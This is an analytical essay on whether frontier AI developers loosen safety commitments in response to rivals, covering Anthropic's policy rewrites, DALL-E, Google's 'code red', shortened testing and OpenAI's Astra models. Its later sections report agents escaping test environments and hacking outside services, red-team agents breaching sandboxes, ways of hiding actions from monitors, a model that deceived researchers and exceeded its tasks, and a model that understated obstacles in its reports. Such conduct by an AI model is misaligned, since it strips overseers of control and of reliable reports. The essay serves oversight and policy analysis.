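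Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, charges that version 3 abandons the commitment to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks. The charge is one of a list of complaints by Calvin that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered the list as a whole by citing, among other things, the company's support for California's Senate Bill 53, its aggressive filtering of biology questions and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these decisions, but he still calls its safety culture inadequate and some of its conduct "deeply disappointing".

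Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, which matters even to people who doubted the old promise, but they don't replace it. Rivals, regulators and employees could use the promise to predict roughly what Anthropic would do when a delay became expensive, and they could hold the company to it. They now have to predict what its executives will decide.

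Anthropic was also nearing the thresholds in its old policy. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the thresholds for AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the main risks of its models pursuing their own goals and how it had addressed them. It was already publishing such reports voluntarily, so this duty was probably not a great burden. Still, a company that expects to reach its thresholds soon has a reason to reconsider what they require, whatever its competitors are doing.

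### The five links

The case lacks the first of the five links, because Anthropic wasn't responding to any identified crossing. The second link is present in the policy's text, where Anthropic replaced a general duty to wait with one that applies in two situations, although it also added public reports and external reviews.

The evidence partly establishes that rivals caused the withdrawal. Appendix A explicitly makes the duty to delay depend on competitors, so they clearly shaped the new rule, and Anthropic publicly gave their expected conduct as its reason. But the approaching thresholds may also explain the change, as may Anthropic's view that its earlier lists of required safeguards had become "overly rigid". Internal drafts from before February 2026 might show which factor mattered most.

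The fourth link requires another developer to lower its standard because Anthropic lowered its own. Google DeepMind's next framework, in April 2026, and OpenAI's, in May, don't appear to be examples of this. Google DeepMind had already dropped the sentence that made its protocols depend on what others adopted. With that sentence in place, it could have cited Anthropic's withdrawal directly. OpenAI's clause gives it less room to cite the withdrawal, because the clause depends on a rival's actual safeguards, not its promises.

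Calvin's list includes a more plausible case of imitation. He says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. Both companies face the same new laws, which is enough to explain the resemblance, though OpenAI could have followed Anthropic.

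Anthropic had not restored the old promise by version 3.4, so the fifth link holds so far. Because the first link is missing, however, the change isn't even a one-step relaxation in the strict sense. It is a relaxation in anticipation, and it could still lead to the first link of a later chain if Anthropic released a highly capable model that it would have held back under its own recommendations.

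## Release and testing decisions that may have followed a rival's

A company can weaken a model's safeguards, or spend less time testing it, without changing its policy. Developers made several decisions of this kind between 2022 and 2025 while their competitors were moving quickly. The best evidence that one company's release loosened a rival's practice comes from Google in the winter after ChatGPT appeared. The ratchet explanation fits OpenAI's handling of its image generator DALL-E 2 less well when the earlier months are included, although that case at first looks more like a ratchet than Google's.

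### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022, OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company admitted users gradually from a waitlist and prohibited violent, sexual and political images, as well as pictures of celebrities and politicians. A Washington Post article from that September, *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*, describes how OpenAI arrived at its rules on faces. About 25 outside researchers had begun looking for flaws in the system that February. They were particularly worried about harassment, and recommended that OpenAI not let users generate or upload photorealistic faces.

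OpenAI followed half of this advice. In a post before Stable Diffusion came out, it said its safety measures included rejecting uploads with realistic faces. But it let the model generate such faces. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said that removing the feature would have kept the company from learning how to offer it safely. Instead of removing it, OpenAI told its testers not to share photorealistic faces on social media.

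Google announced two competing image generators, Imagen and Parti, in May but didn't release them (MIT Technology Review, 2022). Midjourney opened to the public in July, and its chief executive described its content rules as "PG-13", while OpenAI asked users to keep their images "G-rated". The British company Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022 (Willison, *22nd August 2022*, 2022), and anyone could download it. The web version blocked sexual and violent requests, but The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that the downloadable model would have no such restrictions. Stability AI's Emad Mostaque dismissed limits like OpenAI's as a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users".

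About four weeks after a rival released a comparable system with almost no enforced limits, OpenAI, which had been more careful, allowed users to upload and edit photographs of realistic faces. On 28 September it also ended the waitlist.

OpenAI gave other reasons. The message quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) said that users missed trying out outfits and hairstyles on themselves, that a surgeon had used DALL-E to help patients visualise results, and that OpenAI had improved its safety system. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) also cited stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse. These explanations are only moderately good evidence, since a company that felt pressure from a rival would have little reason to admit it. The Washington Post's reporter could also still upload and edit well-known pictures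 of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, which OpenAI's system should have blocked.

The months before Stable Diffusion's release are more informative. OpenAI had already lifted its ban on sharing photorealistic faces in June, which Murati said was partly because the company felt confident it could intervene if something went wrong. OpenAI's timeline lists 200 people with access in March, 1,000 new users a week from April, and a paid beta in June that brought in more than a million people. The beta was a far larger step than the later end of the waitlist, when DALL-E already had 1.5 million users.

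This history makes Stable Diffusion's release in August an unlikely explanation for the whole trend. Competition could still have been a cause. Google had shown its image generators in May, so OpenAI must have known by June that it would soon have competitors.

If OpenAI had been trying to match Stable Diffusion, it might have loosened its rules on sex and violence, where the two systems differed most, but it said it had strengthened those filters. Metz found in *Anyone can now use powerful AI tools to make images* that DALL-E 2 still refused to draw a duck covered in blood after the waitlist ended, although the filter was easy to get around by asking for "a viscous red liquid" instead.

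Observers at the time differed about how Stable Diffusion affected OpenAI. VentureBeat reported the end of the DALL-E 2 waitlist in the context of a growing number of more accessible image generators. Another trade-press report, *OpenAI removes the waitlist for DALL-E 2, allowing anyone to sign up*, suggested that OpenAI was releasing DALL-E cautiously to avoid the kind of controversy that Stable Diffusion had attracted. Both could be true, because a careless rival can take a company's customers while also showing it the consequences of dropping safeguards.

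The less restrictive companies also moved towards OpenAI in some respects. Midjourney added filters, and Stability AI released technology for blocking unsafe images. If each company had been adopting its rivals' weakest safeguards as its new standard, we would expect these two to have loosened their safeguards instead.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google said it would not release its image generator, Imagen, because of "potential risks of misuse", but that it was exploring a framework for releasing it later (Taipei Times, 2022). The newspaper added that big technology companies kept such systems closed as much to protect their intellectual property as for public safety. Google still hadn't released its models in late September, when three competing systems were open to the public.

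OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to declare a "code red" that upended existing plans, according to a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald republished. The Times saw a slide presentation that listed more than 20 products Google intended to unveil in 2023, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

The presentation also described a fast-track approval process called the "Green Lane," which would push the Google employees who checked whether technology was fair and ethical to approve projects more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing the technology. In March 2023, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public.

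This is much stronger evidence of cause than the order of events in the DALL-E case, because the plans come from an internal Google document and directly concern the company's tolerance for risk. As a rough comparison, Google kept Imagen and Parti closed while others released image generators, but hurried its own products after ChatGPT. The most likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT seemed to offer a new way to search for information, and search was Google's main business.

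If so, Google acted because it stood to lose money, not because it had calculated that another chatbot would add little risk when one was already available. That marginal-risk argument would have applied at least as well to image generators, since anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it without restrictions. The threat to Google's business was what had changed by December.

However, ChatGPT's release set a looser kind of precedent rather than being a crossing in the sense of the first link. OpenAI had released a product that Google had been reluctant to release, but companies had not yet published capability thresholds, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some harmful requests. Google also had no published standard against which outsiders could measure the change. A faster review isn't necessarily weaker, because some of the time saved may previously have been spent waiting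 for signatures. Google also said it was still testing its technology internally.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" in the presentation obviously meant "increase". He added that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. Altman was not a neutral judge of Google, but his reaction is relevant to the fourth link because he publicly responded to a rival's lower standard by promising a higher one, whether or not OpenAI kept that promise.

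### Shorter tests and missing reports

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but now had days, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless" and said that OpenAI should be growing more cautious. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the Financial Times drew on eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that the tests had become less thorough, with fewer resources. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) carried the same news. All three articles rely on the Financial Times, so they don't confirm one another, but its eight sources make the original report fairly strong.

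OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. His claim has some merit, because developers increasingly update models without retraining them from scratch, and a small update to a model that testers already know should need less testing than an entirely new model. Automated tests can also put thousands of questions to a model overnight.

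But automation can't speed up every test. An expert who spends several weeks trying to extract useful help with a pathogen, changing approach after each failure, can't do the same work in three days. The number of days is a crude measure of testing quality, but a fall from six months to less than a week is too large to ignore, particularly when the sources also describe fewer resources.

This case fails the five-link test mainly because there is no identified crossing. City AM describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, and Investing.com mentions heightened competition, but neither names a rival's release that led OpenAI to shorten its tests. Competition in general could easily have led OpenAI to shorten them, even if all its rivals had been careful.

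OpenAI and Google each released a model that spring without an accompanying safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, the report in which it usually describes a model's safety tests, saying the model wasn't a frontier model. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March but didn't publish its model card, a comparable report, until about three weeks later.

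OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report after Google had done the same with a powerful model, but only the timing suggests that Google's decision influenced OpenAI's. OpenAI explained its decision by referring to GPT-4.1's abilities and didn't mention Google. Google did eventually publish its report, though outsiders had nothing to examine during the first weeks of use. OpenAI's explanation could permanently narrow the practice of publishing reports if other companies accepted it, since a company can always describe its next release as short of the frontier.

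### A narrower security standard at Anthropic

Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model. The case is a useful contrast because Anthropic didn't blame its rivals for the change, although it could have.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explains the decision separately for the two thresholds that required this level of security. The first concerns models that help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's refusals on almost any subject) than through theft. The second concerns models that can do all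 the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. For that threshold, the company worried about AI systems sabotaging it from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

An AI safety researcher outside Anthropic disputed both arguments soon after the release. A thief might want the model for its commercial value, and copies could then spread to people who wanted weapons. A stolen model that could do a researcher's work might also speed up AI development at a less careful organisation. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that excludes insiders may also be weaker against outsiders. The researcher suspected that the exclusion covered many employees, because it seemed to apply to anyone with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic hadn't said how many people had that access.

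These are serious objections to the reasoning, but they don't show that competition influenced the decision. The same researcher thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections, and that their protections were much weaker. If that was right, Anthropic could at least have tried to invoke the competitor clause in its policy. Instead, it made an argument about how attacks would happen, which would be just as strong or weak if Anthropic had no rivals.

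The more plausible alternative cause is that Anthropic's own deadline was close. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started preparing after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it expected that a model might soon need these protections. If Anthropic missed the security standard, its policy allowed quicker temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, but required it to delete the weights if those measures also failed.

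The critic therefore wondered whether the company had been unable to meet the original standard, but acknowledged that it might have complied through temporary measures. The published record doesn't show which is true. Anthropic said that applying ASL-3 early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them, so its actual protections were getting stronger in the same month that it lowered the written standard.

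Anthropic had previously changed rules that it struggled to follow. Its first policy required a new round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late and that its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The first policy had also required tests to include a safety buffer, so that Anthropic would have warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide this buffer and that the science wasn't good enough to calculate one, so it replaced the fixed figure with a looser requirement. Both changes may have been sensible. They show that a developer can loosen its standards because they are hard to meet, and that this is easy to mistake for a response to a rival.

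### The episodes and the five links

| Episode | A rival crossed without comparable safeguards (1) | The company lowered its standard (2) | The rival's act caused this (3) | Another developer followed (4) | Nobody restored the standard (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allows face uploads and ends the DALL-E waitlist, September 2022 | In a loose sense: Stable Diffusion had few enforced limits, but no thresholds existed | Yes, though it reported better filters | Doubtful, since it had loosened other limits before August | No evidence, and two rivals added protections | Unclear |
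| Google speeds up its reviews, winter 2022 to 2023 | No | Probably, judging by its plans | Probably | No evidence | Unclear, though Google published a safety framework in 2024 |
| OpenAI shortens its tests, reported April 2025 | None identified | Yes, according to eight sources | Only competition in general | No evidence | Unclear |
| GPT-4.1 has no safety report and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is late, spring 2025 | None identified | Yes, in documentation | No evidence beyond the dates | No evidence | Google published its report within weeks; OpenAI issued none at release |
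| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | Arguable, but Anthropic didn't cite it | Yes, in writing | No evidence | No evidence | No restoration before the policy's 2026 rewrite |

No case in the table shows the fourth link. Google's is the only one in which a rival's act probably caused the relaxation, but the rival had released a popular product, not a dangerous capability without safeguards, so the case is at most a precursor of a one-step relaxation.

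Most of the entries for the fifth link are unclear because news organisations report when a company shortens its tests or lifts a restriction, but seldom check a year later whether it has reversed the decision. A record built from news reports will therefore make relaxations look more permanent than they are.

### Why timing is weak evidence of cause

If major releases by competitors happen at random, once every three weeks on average, a company that changes a safety rule for unrelated reasons has a 76% chance of doing so within 30 days of a rival's release. OpenAI's change to its rule on face uploads came within 30 days of a rival's release, four weeks after Stable Diffusion, but most unrelated changes would too.

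If every relaxation that a rival caused also came within 30 days, the timing would favour a causal explanation over coincidence by a factor of only 1.3. Someone who thought it 20% likely that the rival was responsible should raise that to about 25%.

A shorter period helps less than expected, because people who look for a ratchet usually examine several decisions and remember the ones that fit. An unrelated change has a 28% chance of falling within a week of a rival's release. With five unrelated changes, there is an 81% chance that at least one does.

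Two companies can also act at nearly the same time because something else affected both. According to the Washington Post article, the second version of DALL-E used diffusion models, a method then spreading across the industry that made image generation faster and more realistic. Once the method worked, several developers had a product that people wanted, and each had a reason to give more people access. Their decisions would have clustered in the same few months even if none had known about the others.

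Timing can also hide a rival's influence. If a company relaxes its safeguards because it *expects* a rival's release, the change comes before the release, and a search for relaxations after crossings will miss it. A decision may also take so long to carry out that nobody connects it with the event that prompted it. Google's "code red" followed ChatGPT within weeks, but a change to hiring or the testing budget might not show up in a product for a year.

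Better evidence comes from checking what else would be true if the rival was responsible. A company responding to a specific product should relax the safeguards that put it at a disadvantage against that product and leave the others alone. It should relax them less in markets where the rival doesn't operate. It should react less to rivals that don't threaten its business, as Google apparently did in 2022. The DALL-E case fits the first prediction poorly, since OpenAI kept the restrictions that most distinguished DALL-E from Stable Diffusion. Researchers could check the second if a company offered the same model under different rules in different countries.

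### Declared uses of a competitor clause

No company said it was using a competitor clause in any of these decisions, and in most cases the company didn't have one yet. The DALL-E and ChatGPT episodes came before any developer had published a safety framework. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, shortly after the Financial Times reported the shorter tests. Only Anthropic had a clause when it acted, and it gave a different reason for its decision.

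Anthropic's clause was in force from October 2024 until the rewrite of February 2026. The company's public log of policy changes, in its 26 May 2026 edition, records no lowering of safeguards because of a competitor. This is some evidence that none occurred, since the log is detailed enough to include an amendment to a single footnote and evaluations that were three days late. But the log mainly covers changes to the policy's text, so a decision to apply weaker safeguards to one model under the existing text might appear only in that model's system card.

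Even there, readers could overlook it, because Anthropic had promised only to acknowledge the overall risk, not to name the rival or say that it was relying on the clause. Anthropic could have kept that promise with a paragraph about the growing risk from AI that left most readers unaware that a safeguard was missing.

OpenAI's commitment is easier to check because the company has promised to acknowledge the adjustment. The natural place to do so would be the safeguards reports that, according to The Decoder, it plans to publish with each new model. A statement there would be the clearest evidence for the first three links, since OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's crossing, admit its own relaxation and connect the two.

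However, that commitment covers only formal reductions in the safeguards OpenAI requires. It doesn't cover testing time, so OpenAI could shorten its tests further because of a competitor without having to declare it under the clause.

### Relaxations that nobody announces

Shorter testing is particularly hard to detect because it can prevent the discovery that would have triggered stronger safeguards. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each week of expert testing has an independent 20% chance of revealing it. Testers would have a 99.7% chance of finding it within 26 weeks, but if they tested for only one week, they would miss it 80% of the time. The company could then truthfully report that its tests found no crossing, its framework would require no further safeguards, and its existing safeguards would appear to follow the written policy exactly.

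People inside a company may also be unable to report that it has weakened a safety requirement, because they may not know what the old one was. A former OpenAI employee told a journalist in April 2025 that information about safety procedures had been so compartmentalised that it was hard to know what the company had promised to do, or whether anyone had done it.

Outsiders often lack a reliable record of the old practice. The Washington Post and The Decoder disagree even about the rules for DALL-E, which millions of people were discussing at the time. The Decoder wrote in September 2022 that OpenAI had barred DALL-E from generating faces until a few days earlier. According to The Washington Post, DALL-E could generate faces from the start, but testers weren't supposed to share them until June. The Washington Post interviewed Murati and gives a more detailed sequence, so its version is probably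 right. If only The Decoder's version had survived, OpenAI would seem to have dropped two restrictions on faces just after Stable Diffusion appeared, and the case for a ratchet would look considerably stronger than it is.

Leaks fill some of these gaps, but unevenly. The public knows about Google's "Green Lane" because the New York Times saw a presentation, and about OpenAI's shorter tests because eight people talked to the Financial Times. Companies with fewer, more loyal or more frightened employees will have fewer leaks, regardless of how they behave. The known episodes therefore can't show how common quiet relaxations are, or which company makes them most often.

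Developers could easily make such changes visible. For each model, a company could publish the dates on which testing began and ended, the number of outside testers, whether they had the final version, and every safeguard it applied to the previous model but not to this one. Readers could then see, without waiting for a leak, that testing had fallen from 26 weeks to one. To learn why, an auditor would still need the company's internal records from before the decision.

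## Cases in which developers held or raised their standards

Leaks and news reports are more likely to reveal a safeguard that a company dropped than one it kept, so anyone looking for a ratchet can easily miss evidence against it. The strongest such evidence would be a developer keeping a costly safeguard while a rival sells a similar model without it. A developer tightening its rules after its own accident is weaker evidence, because this doesn't show how it would respond to a careless rival.

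### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls the decision proactive, but the company's policy already required the stronger standard for any model it had not yet determined to be far enough below a threshold.

The ASL-3 classifiers check questions and answers in real time, but block only a narrow range of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also reported more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte file, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic's own limits were preliminary, and it expected to tighten them.

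Anthropic didn't mention a rival in its explanation. If the outside researcher who criticised its security standard was right about OpenAI's and Google's models, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards while comparable models were on sale with much weaker safeguards. However, this was a fairly easy test of Anthropic's resolve, since the classifiers required only a moderate amount of extra computing and few customers ask about such weapons.

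Anthropic has kept the protections in place. It had said it might remove them if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, but in its 2026 policy it plans to maintain them, or stronger ones, for models with this ability.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it classed ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its users, as High in biology. OpenAI had set its High threshold, and the requirement for safeguards at that level, in April, before Claude Opus 4 came out. This suggests that it would have needed these safeguards whatever Anthropic did. It may still have been following Anthropic, which had published a detailed report two months earlier in the hope of helping other companies build similar protections. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company also described in June 2025 how it was strengthening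 safeguards as its models approached the High level, but that description came after Anthropic's decision and so doesn't rule out imitation.

Anthropic's example may still have influenced how OpenAI applied its rule. When test results are ambiguous, a company might find it awkward to decide that its model needs no extra protection just after a competitor has decided the opposite, though this is only a guess about motives. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI still rated its newest models High in biology and chemistry in November 2026.

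### The first model at the Critical level

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release, played no part in the incident. But on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules.

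OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was classified as Critical, the first time the company had placed a model at this level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

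OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. The company had also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, and it refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in one set of tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic monitors could stop a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these checks might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

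OpenAI's handling of Astra can be read as an example of a developer keeping to its safety threshold. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened the safeguards, restricted the most dangerous uses and accepted that some customers would be annoyed. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention any rival's weaker safeguards or invoke the competitor clause.

On the other reading, OpenAI crossed its own line. The headline of Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the company "releases it anyway". OpenAI released the model only 27 days after its first warning. Critical is the highest level in the framework, so there is no further level that would require the company to do more. OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough while it was rewriting the framework that contains the standard, a rewrite that Axios'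 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August.

The figures don't show whether the safeguards were sufficient. If 8.5% of harmful requests get past the model's refusals, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers and stricter rules for suspicious accounts, which might catch that attacker. But *Path to Astra* gives no comparable figure for all the safeguards combined.

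The first reading is closer to what OpenAI had promised, because its framework never ruled out releasing a Critical model. The second reveals a weakness in the promise itself. This case would support the ratchet claim only if OpenAI had accepted weaker safeguards because a rival had done so, and nothing in its explanation suggests that. The company compares Astra's cyber abilities only with those of its own earlier model, so the announcement doesn't show whether competitors were selling anything comparable.

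The release could still start a later ratchet. A developer that uses a moving baseline can now count GPT-6 Astra among the models already available, but an honest comparison would have to be with the restricted version that the public can use.

That distinction matters because the unrestricted model is very capable. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network. With its cyber safeguards switched off, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra obtained an encrypted version of the administrator's password in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded every time, though more slowly, and OpenAI's earlier models had never succeeded. The simulated network had no security team watching for attacks, so the test doesn't show that either model could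 break into a real company unnoticed, but it suggests that the safeguards are the public's main protection.

So far, OpenAI has tightened its limits on cyber use. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter default restrictions than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI admits this makes the new model less useful for permitted security work. The company had good reason for caution, since the new model ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts in one internal test, up from 31.5%.

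### Pauses in training

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its most advanced models several times between July and November 2026. Some of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward.

| What OpenAI held back | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Two weeks, following the July incident | To secure its research systems |
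| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | To set stricter safety and security requirements |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI never released it, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | The model did not stay within its instructions reliably enough |

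The first two pauses followed the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the response was substantial. But smaller training runs continued during the pause.

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and, after 11 days, resumed training with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this only on 23 October, three weeks after resuming. A day earlier, the research organisations METR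 and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

The pauses were short, but even a short pause can raise a standard if stricter rules remain afterwards. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by its models, and monitors more of its training. If it keeps these rules when they slow the development of a later model, the standard will have risen even though training resumed.

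However, the pauses are not strong evidence against a ratchet. OpenAI was responding to its own models' behaviour, and further incidents would have damaged its reputation and exposed it to legal action. A company can react sharply to its own accident and still relax its safeguards when a rival crosses a threshold.

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model is more relevant, because Amodei described it as proactive. Anthropic had just declared its threshold for automated AI research met, and it held back in the same month that its main rival, OpenAI, released GPT-6.2 Astra. But Anthropic was also about to list its shares, which gave it a reason to look careful. The postponement is too recent to show how much delay the company will accept.

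### A cancelled model and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, telling Bloomberg in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

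This decision is better evidence of restraint than a new rule that affects few customers, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new flagship model to sell. Businesses also don't want a model that ignores its instructions, and releasing one soon after the Hugging Face incident would have been a commercial risk as well as a safety risk.

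Competitive pressure continued after the cancellation became public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed a better score than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work.

It is unclear whether the replacement met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the replacement was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. The replacement may have been much better than the cancelled model and still slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests to rule out that OpenAI lowered its standard.

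The rest of the safety report is mixed. OpenAI found that the new model was better at evading monitoring in some tests, and adjusted the model's refusals after its resistance to jailbreaks had declined. It is also the first publicly released model that OpenAI has classed as High in AI self-improvement. According to Infobae, before OpenAI expanded the model's use inside the company, it built a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the declines plainly, but doubts that its precautions would be enough at the highest level of danger.

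### A promise that OpenAI only partly matched

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators inside Anthropic access similar to an employee's. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Altman quickly endorsed the idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest case considered here of one developer's higher standard prompting another to promise a similar one. Both companies also faced other pressures. They had recently had security incidents, and later that month they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent audits.

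Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of September that the promises might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. Anthropic was the first to act, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

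Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator, which is less reassuring. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

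OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks on site |
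| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

This is far more than OpenAI had offered a few months earlier, when the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But it is less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

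The terms partly protect the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

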